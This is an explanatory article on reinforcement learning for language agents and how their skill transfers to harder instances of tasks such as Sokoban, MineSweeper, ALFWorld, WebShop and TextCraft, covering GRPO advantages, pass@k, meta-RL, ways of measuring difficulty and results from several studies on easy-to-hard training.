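# How reinforcement-learned language agents cope with harder instances of a task

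## Language agents, reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

A language agent is a program in which a large language model acts on an environment, such as a puzzle, a website or a simulated house, by writing its next action as text. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. The tasks an agent faces after training may be harder than the ones it trained on. Researchers have often studied how much of its skill carries over, using small puzzles and games whose difficulty they can set exactly.

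In a typical study, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Every training board measured six cells by six and held two boxes. They then tested the trained agent on boards with more boxes. The agent gets up to three tries at a board, and before the second and third it can read its own notes on what went wrong. It could therefore solve a harder board on the first try, because what it learned in training carries over, or on a later try, because it learned from a failed one.

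### The agent loop

At each turn of the Sokoban game, the software around the model (the harness) writes a prompt containing the rules, the starting board, the moves so far and the current board. The board appears as rows of characters, with # for a wall, X for a box and O for a target. The model first writes out its reasoning about where the boxes are and which squares would trap them. It then writes its moves (up, down, left or right) between tags that mark them as an action. The harness carries out the moves and puts the new board into the next prompt.

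This way of interleaving reasoning and action comes from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, which treats a written thought as one more kind of action. After an ordinary action, the environment returns an observation. A thought doesn't change the environment and only adds to the context, the text that the model reads before it writes more. At step $t$ the context is the whole history $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and the agent's policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. The main experiments used a frozen model, which means that its weights, the numbers set by training, never changed. Anything such an agent learns about the current board therefore has to be in the context.

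Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that it was already common for language models before agents became popular, but in a simpler form. In that form, the model reads one prompt, writes one response and receives one score. An agent acts many times before it receives a score, each action can change what it sees next, and it may never see the full state of its environment.

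### From a score to a change in the weights

An instance is one concrete problem, such as one Sokoban board. An attempt, called an "episode" in many papers, is one run at an instance, from its start to success, failure or the step limit. In the simplest setup, the environment gives a single reward when the attempt ends. Jiang and colleagues set this reward at 10 for success and 0 for failure.

Because the model samples its words with some randomness, the same agent can solve a board on one attempt and fail on the next. Training therefore aims to raise the expected return, which is the average reward over all the attempts the agent might make, each weighted by its probability. Many methods also apply a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that a reward counts for less the more steps away it lies. The standard way to raise the expected return is the policy gradient, which Xi, Guo and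 colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write for language agents as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the expected return, $\tau$ for an attempt, $R(\tau)$ for its reward and $s_t$ for everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which moving the weights makes action $a_t$ more likely. The method runs some attempts and, for each one, shifts the weights to make its actions more likely, in proportion to its reward.

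One weakness of the formula is that it gives every action in an attempt the same push, including a mistake that later moves happened to repair. Long attempts make this worse. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that a single attempt at a simulated household task can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens (word fragments), with perhaps one reward at the very end.

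Learning from a handful of attempts is also noisy, because they give a poor estimate of an average. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the agent should have done, from the reward. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes attempts that beat the baseline more likely and those that fall short less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict the return. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) saves a good deal of memory by doing without this network. GRPO instead has the agent make a group of attempts at the same instance and uses their average reward as the baseline.

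Suppose the agent makes four attempts at one board and solves it once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The advantages for the other possible outcomes are as follows.

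| Successes in four attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none occurred |

In the first and last rows, all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed. Every advantage is then zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, though a separate term still keeps the model close to its starting point. If an agent solves a certain kind of board once in a hundred attempts, then with groups of eight, the size that Xi and colleagues use, about 92% of its groups will contain no success. With the groups of 24 that Jiang and colleagues use for ordinary reinforcement learning, the figure is still about 79%. An agent can hardly learn from instances it almost never solves, which is a practical reason to begin with easier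 ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also give very easy and very hard instances a disproportionate influence on the weights, because groups with nearly uniform results have a small standard deviation. Feng and colleagues call this a difficulty bias and make the division optional.

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) keeps GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and adds a comparison of single actions taken from an identical state, either in different attempts or at different moments in the same attempt. In the GiGPO paper's example, two attempts at an online purchase pass through the same page of search results. One agent clicks a wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. The other clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. GiGPO ranks the right item first, the wrong item second (its reward came later and was discounted more) and the next-page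 click last. It then multiplies this step-level advantage by a weight $\omega$ and adds it to the advantage of the whole attempt. Both algorithms remain in use. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trains its agents with each, again in groups of eight.

### Attempts, trials and pass@k

In GRPO, each attempt at a board is made without information from the others, whereas the agent in the opening case carries something over from one of its three attempts to the next. A trial is a series of attempts at the same instance during which the agent keeps some memory of the earlier ones. For Jiang and colleagues, a trial ends at the first success or after the third attempt, and each new attempt restarts from the same initial state. The memory holds the record of earlier attempts, the agent's reflections, or both. A reflection is a note the agent writes after failing,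 meant to guide its next attempt. Not all papers use "trial" this way. *ADaPT* (2023), a paper on how agents can break tasks into parts, uses "trials" for separate single attempts.

The common measure of success over several tries is pass@k, the share of instances that the agent solves at least once within $k$ attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed how to estimate it when the attempts are independent. They sample $n$ attempts per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ successes, and average over problems the quantity

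$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of calculating pass@k directly from the success rate is biased. In this example, the success rate is 0.3, so the shortcut gives 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

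The estimator works because independent attempts are interchangeable. Within a trial, later attempts depend on earlier ones, so an evaluator has to count directly how many instances the agent has solved by its first, second and third attempt. Jiang and colleagues also call these figures pass@k, so a reader has to check each time whether memory linked the attempts. Pass@k can rise with more attempts even without learning. An agent with no memory and a 30% chance of success on every attempt will solve 30% of its instances by the first attempt, 51% by the second and 66% by the third. Only a rise beyond what independent attempts would give, called the adaptation gain, points to learning within the trial.

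Xi and colleagues use the similar-looking avg@8 for the mean score over eight attempts, so an instance that the agent solves in two of the eight contributes 0.25 to avg@8 but 1 to pass@8.

### Training an agent to learn

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for solving an instance in one attempt and does not directly reward failures that help later attempts. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the agent's ability to learn. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to one task over a trial. In the outer loop, the training algorithm uses the results from many tasks to change the agent so that it adapts better. In their example, practice in a single kitchen teaches a robot cook where things are in that kitchen, while practice across many kitchens can teach it how to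 find its way around a new one. For language agents, the inner loop can run entirely in the context, where the agent reads its earlier attempts or reflections and behaves differently, and only the outer loop changes the weights. Jiang and colleagues train their agent, LaMer, this way and give early attempts credit for successes later in the trial. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the idea with reflections to agents that search for answers, while *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) omits reflection prompts and relies on the plain record of interaction. Beck and colleagues caution that meta-RL fits a way of learning to the training tasks, which may work less well on tasks unlike them, and harder instances are one such case.

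### The recurring environments

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes, one at a time, until every target has a box on it. Any box may go on any target. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner is permanently stuck, and unless that corner is a target, the attempt is lost however many steps remain. The whole board is visible from the start, so a failed attempt reveals nothing new about the board, though it may well expose a bad plan.

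In **MineSweeper**, the training set-up of Jiang and colleagues hides three mines on a six-by-six grid. Each turn the agent opens one cell, and the first is always safe. An opened cell shows how many of its eight neighbours hold mines; if none do, the surrounding safe area opens automatically. Opening a mine ends the attempt, and opening every safe cell wins. This is a simplified form of the game in *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models* (2023), where models could also right-click and middle-click. Every attempt in a trial starts from the same state, so an agent that remembers which mine ended its first attempt can avoid it in the second.

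*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns scenes from a visual household simulator into text games. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, examining it under a lamp, putting it somewhere after cleaning, heating or cooling it, and putting two objects in the same place. The agent sees only what is near it. One room in the prompts of Jiang and colleagues lists eighteen places to go, including six drawers and six shelves. The goal there is to put a mug in a desk, and most of the work is finding the mug.

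*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent reads a customer's request, searches for products, and clicks through results and options until it buys something, which ends the attempt. The reward, from 0 to 1, is the share of required attributes, options and price limit that the purchase meets, reduced if the product is the wrong type. The agent never sees the list of attributes used to calculate the score. For example, a request for a waterproof sneaker with soft soles, in black and blue, for under 90 dollars has four requirements. A pair that is right in all but colour earns 0.75, but only a reward of 1 counts as a success.

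*ADaPT* introduced TextCraft, a text game in which the agent makes items from Minecraft. The agent can fetch raw ingredients, check its inventory and craft things using the recipes in its prompt. Recipes may name a general category, so the agent has to know that oak planks will do where a recipe asks for planks. Some ingredients must themselves be crafted. A beehive, for example, takes planks and honeycomb, and the planks have their own recipe. The recipes for an item therefore form a tree, and *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a training framework that includes TextCraft, grades the game's tasks by the depth of that tree, from one to four.

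## What makes one instance of a task harder than another

Besides adding boxes, Jiang and colleagues could have made their Sokoban boards harder by enlarging them or rearranging the walls, which they list as the game's other two controls on difficulty. Across the recurring environments, an instance can be harder in at least six ways:

- It has more objects to keep track of, such as boxes.
- The board is larger, or the house has more drawers to search.
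- The shortest solution takes more steps.
- Subtasks nest more deeply, as in TextCraft's recipes.
- The agent sees less at the start, as in MineSweeper.
- The agent has more chances to make a mistake it can't undo, such as pushing a box into a corner, opening a mine or buying the wrong shoes.

These rarely change one at a time.

### What one more box or mine changes

A six-by-six Sokoban board with a wall around the edge and no walls inside has 4 × 4 = 16 free cells. Two identical boxes can occupy them in 120 ways, and the player can stand on any of the other 14 cells, so there are at most 120 × 14 = 1,680 placements. The table gives the same count for three and four boxes and adds the share of placements with at least one box in a corner.

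| Boxes | Ways to place the boxes | Placements of boxes and player | Share with a box in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 1,680 | 45% |
| 3 | 560 | 7,280 | 61% |
| 4 | 1,820 | 21,840 | 73% |

Each extra box adds positions to consider and usually adds pushes to the solution. It also takes up room and raises the share of positions from which the agent can't recover, such as those with a box stuck in a corner that isn't a target. A box against a wall is nearly as awkward, because the agent can't get behind it to push it away from the wall. On this board, 12 of the 16 free cells touch the outer wall.

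A 36-cell MineSweeper board is harder with five mines than with three because the agent has more possible layouts to rule out, starts with less information and faces more cells that end the game if clicked. Three mines can lie in 7,140 different layouts and five in 376,992. The extra mines also slow the game down, because fewer clicks open a whole safe area at once. If the first click lands away from the edge and the mines lie at random among the other 35 cells, the chance that it opens an area is about 45% with three mines and 25% with five.

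Some benchmarks deliberately vary several sources of difficulty at once. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents 37 grid-world tasks at four levels, from easy to expert. The levels scale the grid size, the number of objects, the complexity of the constraints and the length of an attempt. If an agent's score falls from one level to the next, the score alone can't show which of these caused the drop.

### Why counts are only a rough guide

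The counts include positions that no actual game would reach, and they give a hopeless position the same weight as a promising one. In Sokoban they cover positions the agent could see, while in MineSweeper they cover layouts it can't tell apart at the start. A 17-fold difference in the counts therefore doesn't mean that five-mine MineSweeper is 17 times as hard as four-box Sokoban.

One board can be harder than another without having more possible layouts. A 36-cell Minesweeper board has 7,140 layouts with either three mines or 33, because choosing 33 mined cells is the same as choosing three safe ones. But with 33 mines, after the first click the agent would have to find the two remaining safe cells among 35, largely by luck. In Sokoban, an example board in the prompts of Jiang and colleagues has three inner walls, which leave 13 free cells and at most 858 placements, about half as many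 as on the open board. But inner walls also block routes and create new corners, so the board may well be harder.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one cell wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between. The solution is to keep walking in the same direction. A 30-cell corridor has only 435 placements with the player on the correct side of the box, about a quarter of the number for the open two-box board. Yet three reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-oss 120B) became unreliable once the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues think the models mostly lost count of the cells. Even with a planning program to help it, GPT-5 mini did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, possibly because a vertical corridor puts every cell on a new line of text.

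How hard an instance is depends partly on the harness. In this test, the models had to write out the whole plan without seeing the board again, and one extra move counted as a failure, even though it would do nothing in a real game. An agent that sees the board after every move doesn't need to count 30 cells in advance.

### Generator settings, reference models and people

The simplest measure of difficulty is a setting of the program that generates the instances, such as the number of boxes in a box-pushing puzzle. An experimenter can set it exactly before any model runs, but it tracks difficulty only on average. A board with three boxes, each one push from its target, is easier than a board with two boxes that block each other.

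Raising a difficulty setting can also make an instance impossible for reasons that have little to do with skill. Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 12 tokens per move, so eight disks take 3,060 tokens and ten take 12,276, not counting any reasoning. It leaves out instances whose shortest solution would exceed the model's output limit. When agents have a step limit, instances also need to be checked to make sure their shortest solution fits within it.

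Srivastava and colleagues also grade whole tasks by complexity class, which describes how the time or memory needed to solve a kind of problem grows with its size. A task's class is a poor guide to how hard a single instance is. Sokoban belongs to a very hard class, but it includes boards as simple as the corridors.

Another approach is to run a reference model on each instance and call the ones it seldom solves hard. Xi and colleagues did this in five environments, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score over eight attempts at each task to split the training tasks into an easy and a hard group of similar size. The method suits tasks with no obvious difficulty setting, such as shopping requests. But it is circular here, because Xi and colleagues went on to train the same model, and its lower score on the hard group before training follows from how they chose the group. Their other model,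 the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, provides better evidence, because they didn't use it to sort the tasks and it also scored lower on the hard group in all five environments before training. However, it comes from the same family and may share the larger model's weaknesses.

What counts as "hard" also varies by environment. On the hard test tasks, the untrained 7B model averaged 10.4 out of 100 in SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine, and 47.9 in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. Chance also affects which tasks are labeled hard, since a model that solves a task 30% of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing it eight times in a row. If an experimenter sorts tasks by eight attempts and then reuses those attempts as the baseline, the hard group's scores will tend to rise on the next run, even without training.

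One way to weaken the circularity is to use many models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected published results on six sets of test questions, with more than 4,000 language models for each set. They then fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly as

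$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. If every model answers every question, the estimates of $\beta_i$ put the questions in the same order of difficulty as the share of models that got them right.

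Kordi and colleagues divided each set into ten equal groups by difficulty. Two newer models, whose results were not used to estimate difficulty, also did worse as the groups got harder. Faulty answer keys explained little of the difficulty. The hardest group of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, contained five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of the group. The approach needs results from a great many models on the same instances, which are far easier to get for exam questions than for newly generated Sokoban boards.

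The ten groups also reveal differences in transfer that a two-way split can hide. Kordi and colleagues trained seven models to imitate correct answers from one group at a time, then tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring groups, shrank as the gap in difficulty grew and sometimes turned into losses. When questions are split only into an easy and a hard half, many of the "hard" ones are only slightly harder than some of the training questions. Xi and colleagues, who used such a split, found much broader transfer. But they trained agents with reinforcement learning, so the coarser split is only one possible reason for the difference.

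Measuring difficulty by human performance avoids the circularity, and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, was calibrated on human players. But tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. Monti and colleagues call their corridors trivial for people, which is hard to doubt, though they ran no human trial. In the data of Kordi and colleagues, a question rated as third-grade science asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest tenth, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question about a coating technique, high power impulse magnetron sputtering, falls in the easiest tenth. The technique's name almost gives the answer away, because one of the options mentions short, intense plasma pulses.

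Kordi and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between their estimates and human-based measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. They used only the top level of MATH, and this narrow range could hide a real relationship. Their human-based measures included school grades, expert ratings and the lengths of questions and answers, but not how often people answered correctly. The results show that models often fail on different questions from the ones people expect to be hard, though human success rates might match the models' results better.

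For studies of transfer, the generator setting is the best starting point because it doesn't depend on any model's results. A reference model's success rate can then confirm that instances get harder as the setting rises.

### Harder instances, different tasks and new environments

A harder instance of a task has the same rules, kind of goal and available actions as an easier one. A different task changes the goal within the same environment. A new environment changes what the agent sees, what it can do or how the world responds. For example, an agent in BabyAI can turn, move and pick things up, while in WebShop it can only search and click. Xi and colleagues therefore test harder tasks and new environments separately.

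A task can be both new to an agent and a harder version of one it trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained on four types of ALFWorld task and held back two, cooling an object and placing two objects. Cooling is a different task from heating but about as hard. With prompting alone, the agent succeeded at cooling 42.8% of the time and at heating 44.8%. Placing two objects is also new, but it is a harder version of placing one. The prompted agent succeeded at placing two objects 21.2% of the time and at placing one 91.9%. If a trained agent does badly at placing two objects, the cause could be the novelty or the difficulty.

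In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) changed the environments in existing benchmarks of office and command-line work, while keeping the core goal, the underlying facts and the conditions for completion the same. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed changes to where information was, how files and records related to each other, and what the agent had to do before an action became available. Automatic checks confirmed that the agent could still recover the original facts and finish the task. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next round, for up to ten rounds.

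In one task, the agent has to match customer, bank and invoice records and report any discrepancies. In the original environment, it can open three files to see the records. After the first round of changes, it must query links and prepare an export before it can view them. In the second round, it must also recover an archive and an index, and the third adds constraints on how the data is encoded. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made three tool calls in the original environment and scored 0.98. In the final version, it made 171 calls and scored zero because it reached the 50-turn limit while still gathering the records.

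All six models that Jing and colleagues tested did worse in the altered environments of all three benchmarks. On Claw-Eval-Live, a set of 105 workplace tasks, Claude Opus 5 fell from 86.7% to 28.6% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 82.9% to 5.7%. Most of the added difficulty came from steps that depended on one another. Jing and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model on 15 of the altered tasks, and it solved none. When they removed the dependencies but kept the facts, it solved all 15, and the average number of turns fell from 50 to 19.

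These falls might have been smaller with a larger turn budget, since many attempts ended at the turn limit and some of them might have succeeded with more turns. The DeepSeek model's fall is also slightly circular, in the way described above. Jing and colleagues used its failures to decide when to stop altering a task, so they tended to keep going until that model failed. The other five models played no part in that decision, and they still fell to between 13% and 29% on Claw-Eval-Live.

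Under the definitions above, this method keeps the task and changes the environment. The agent faces more steps and deeper nesting, but also procedures that the original lacked. The altered and original environments seem to require some of the same skills. Jing and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on records of attempts in altered environments. These models scored 7 to 14.6 percentage points higher on the original benchmarks than copies trained on the same number of attempts from unaltered environments.

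### Harder within the training range and beyond it

Suppose a developer trains an agent on TextCraft items whose recipe trees are one to four levels deep. Four-level items are the hardest in the training range, and the agent may do well on them because it has practised them. Five-level items are outside that range, so success on them shows that the skill extends to deeper recipes than the agent practised. For the agents of Jiang and colleagues, every board with more than two boxes or three mines is beyond the training level.

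An instance can be outside the training range in one respect and inside it in another. A three-box board that takes ten moves has an unfamiliar number of boxes, but its solution may be shorter than those of many two-box training boards. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the third box by comparing that board with two-box boards whose solutions are equally long. Xi and colleagues' hard group is more ambiguous because they defined it by success rate. A hard shopping request may have no more requirements than an easy one, in which case an agent trained on the easy group has already practised on requests with that many requirements.

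The training data can also cover a wider range of difficulty than the agent learned from. If a developer using GRPO includes four-box boards in training and the agent never solves one, it learns nothing from them. For frontier models, outsiders usually don't know the training data in enough detail to say where the range ends.

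## Training on easier instances and testing once on harder ones

The most direct way to measure how much of an agent's skill carries over is to train it on easier instances, then find what fraction of harder ones it solves on the first try. This success rate is the agent's single-attempt transfer. Averaging several attempts, as avg@8 does, gives a steadier estimate, provided that the agent starts each attempt with no memory of the others.

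A success rate alone doesn't show how much the easy training achieved. If an agent solves 20% of hard instances, that is a poor result if training on hard instances would have brought it to 80%, and a good one if such training would have brought it to 22%. The recovered share makes this comparison. Let $S_0$ be the untrained agent's score on hard instances, $S_E$ its score on them after training on easy instances, and $S_H$ its score after training on hard ones. Then

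$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_E - S_0}{S_H - S_0}.$$

A share of 1 means training on easy instances helped as much as training on hard ones. The share exceeds 1 if training on easy instances helped more. It becomes unreliable when training on hard instances barely helps, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Transfer in five environments

Xi and colleagues trained a 3B and a 7B model (with about 3 and 7 billion weights) separately in each of five environments, using only the easy half of the training tasks, only the hard half, or both. Neither half had many more tasks than the other, with 2,104 easy and 1,826 hard tasks in WebShop and 235 and 209 in TextCraft. The table gives the 7B model's average scores on the hard test tasks and the recovered shares calculated from them, with the 3B model's recovered shares in the last column. WebShop and BabyAI award partial credit,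 so their scores aren't exactly success rates.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy | Trained on hard | Recovered share, 7B | Recovered share, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

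Training on easy tasks usually gave the agent most of the improvement it would have gained from training on hard ones. That share was lowest on SearchQA for both models. On TextCraft, it was low for the 7B model but the highest of all for the 3B model. The TextCraft figures are uncertain because there are only 43 hard test tasks, so the 7B model's 9.9-point gap between easy and hard training is about four tasks. The scores also have no error bars.

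One likely reason for the high shares is that an untrained agent fails many attempts for reasons that have little to do with the task's difficulty, such as not knowing which commands work or when to stop searching. It can learn these things on easy tasks and use them on hard ones. In ALFWorld, every invalid command returns "Nothing happens", with no hint of what was wrong. In BabyAI, training the 3B model on easy tasks cut its average attempt from 10.8 turns to 4.2, because it went more directly to its target.

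The gains are also mostly specific to the training environment. When Xi and colleagues tested their agents in the four environments they hadn't trained in, scores rose by only about 3 points on average, compared with roughly 15 to 79 points in the training environment. The 7B agent trained in BabyAI fell from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop, apparently because it had come to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at each step.

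There is less of this to learn in SearchQA, because the only actions are to search and to answer. Much of the difficulty lies in finding and recognising a particular fact, which may not get easier with practice on other questions. The easy questions may also have been too easy to be useful. The 7B model scored 79.6 on the easy test questions before any training. If the training questions were similar, many groups of eight attempts would have been all correct, and such groups give GRPO no training signal. Training on hard questions raised the 7B model's score on easy ones to 93.3, while training on easy questions raised it only to 85.8. The 3B model started lower on the easy questions, at 63.7, gained more from training on them, and had the higher recovered share.

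The opposite problem may explain why the 3B model did better on hard TextCraft tasks after easy training than after hard training. Before training, it solved 2.3% of the hard test tasks. At that rate, about 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, compared with about 25% for the 7B model, which started at 16%.

### Whether to train on easy tasks first

The same calculation suggests that training on easy tasks before hard ones could help. After training on easy tasks, the 3B model solved 49.4% of the hard TextCraft tasks. If its chance of success were the same on every hard task, fewer than 1% of its groups would contain no success, so it could learn something from nearly every task.

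Xi and colleagues tested this by training on both halves with the easy tasks first, the hard tasks first, or the two shuffled together. On the full test set, easy-first training beat hard-first training by 0.7 to 3.7 points in nine of ten comparisons across five environments and two model sizes, and it beat shuffled training in seven. The clearest gain was on the hard TextCraft tasks, where the 7B model scored 64.0 with easy-first training, 57.0 with hard-first training and 57.3 with hard tasks alone.

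Xi and colleagues write that easy-first training achieves the best results in most cases, but it had the highest overall score of all the training methods in only five of the ten cases. In SearchQA, the 3B model did best with shuffled training. The 7B model did best with hard tasks alone in both SearchQA and ALFWorld. In WebShop, the 7B model scored 77.5 on hard tasks after training on easy ones, and a second stage of training on hard tasks did not change that score.

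The paper's ALFWorld scores for the 7B model with shuffled training are inconsistent. It reports 97.7 on easy tasks, 97.2 on hard tasks and 92.0 on all tasks, but an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The overall score appears again elsewhere in the paper, so the error is probably in the score for hard tasks. The comparisons above therefore use only overall scores for shuffled training.

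*AgentGym-RL* introduces a related method, ScalingInter-RL, which keeps the tasks the same and gradually gives the agent more turns to finish them. In its search environment, an agent allowed ten turns from the start improved quickly and then collapsed, while one limited to five turns learned steadily but plateaued. Starting with a low limit and raising it in stages worked better than either. The 7B agent trained this way beat its counterpart with a fixed limit in all five environments, by 2 to 6.5 points. Some of these margins amount to only a few tasks, such as two out of 100 in TextCraft.

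### Harder tasks within and beyond the training range

Xi and colleagues count a task as hard if the untrained 7B model scored low on it, so their hard tasks need not be more complicated than the tasks the agent practised. The high recovered shares therefore do not establish that an agent trained on easy tasks can handle more complicated ones almost as well as if it had practised them.

*AgentGym-RL* has 100 TextCraft test tasks, 28 of which have recipe trees three or four levels deep. Xi and colleagues, who trained their agents with the AgentGym-RL framework, also have 100 TextCraft test tasks and label 43 of them hard. If these are the same 100 tasks, which seems likely, at least 15 of the hard ones have trees only one or two levels deep.

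The scores by depth in *AgentGym-RL* are a better guide to how agents cope as tasks become more complicated. The paper doesn't list the number of tasks at each depth, but the percentages imply the numbers below.

| Depth of recipe tree | Test tasks | 7B untrained | 7B trained | 3B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 80.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 41 | 41.5% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 25 | 0% | 72.0% | 28.0% |
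| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two trained agents score almost the same on shallow tasks but very differently at depth three. An overall score obscures much of this difference because nearly three-quarters of the test tasks are shallow.

The zero at depth four is based on only three tasks. An agent that could solve such tasks 60% of the time would still fail all three about 6% of the time. Other models' results show how noisy the depth-four scores are. OpenAI's o3 solved 84% of the depth-three tasks but none at depth four, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B solved 40% at depth three and one of the three at depth four. The 7B agent trained with a growing turn limit also solved one depth-four task.

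The 72% at depth three may understate the trained agent's skill. Six quite different models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all scored 84%, or 21 out of 25, and no model did better. Perhaps they all failed the same four tasks because those tasks are faulty or can't be finished within the turn limit. If so, the trained 7B agent solved 18 of the 21 solvable tasks.

These scores don't show whether skill extends beyond the training range, because *AgentGym-RL* doesn't break down its training tasks by depth. The agent may have trained on all four depths. In that case, the table shows how well it learned each depth, and the low scores on deep items may partly reflect how few of them it saw. Measuring transfer would require retraining the agent without the deeper items and testing it again.

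### From one box to two on a larger board

In a small Sokoban experiment reported in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on six-by-six boards with one box and tested it on ten-by-ten boards with two. The agent solved 0.9% of the larger boards on a single attempt, and 3.1% at least once in eight independent attempts.

The agent could solve many of the smaller boards it had practised on. The model was probably Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, since its untrained score in another game matches the one listed alongside this test. That model solved 59.8% of the smaller boards after the same training. The training method, SPA, first has the model play the game while describing the current board and predicting the next one. The experimenters replace its descriptions and predictions with the true boards, then train the model to imitate the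 corrected records before starting reinforcement learning. The prompt also gives the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets.

The jump in difficulty was large. With a wall around the edge and none inside, a six-by-six board allows 240 placements of one box and the player, while a ten-by-ten board with two boxes allows 124,992. Because the board size and the number of boxes changed together, the result doesn't show which change made the agent fail. Testing the agent on a small board with two boxes and a large board with one would help separate the two effects.

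Chen and colleagues still see a benefit from SPA, because a comparison agent that they describe as trained directly on the harder, large boards solved only 0.1% of them. But in the same table, the comparison score for FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, is identical to the untrained model's score. The 0.1% may therefore also come from an untrained model. If so, there is no score for training on hard boards, and the recovered share can't be calculated.

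Training on easier instances may help an agent learn harder ones, even if it can't solve them immediately. Chen and colleagues trained a FrozenLake agent by imitation on four-by-four grids, then by reinforcement learning on six-by-six grids. It learned faster and finished with a higher score than agents that skipped the imitation stage, but did less well than an agent that completed both stages on the larger grid. Its advantage over the agents that skipped imitation came partly from extra training data that they didn't get.

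### Splitting a hard instance into easier ones

Some hard instances consist of easier ones. If a language model can reliably add up a list of eight digits but not a list of 32, a program can split the long list into four short ones, have the model add up each, and then combine the results. In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) trained an agent to decide when to do this.

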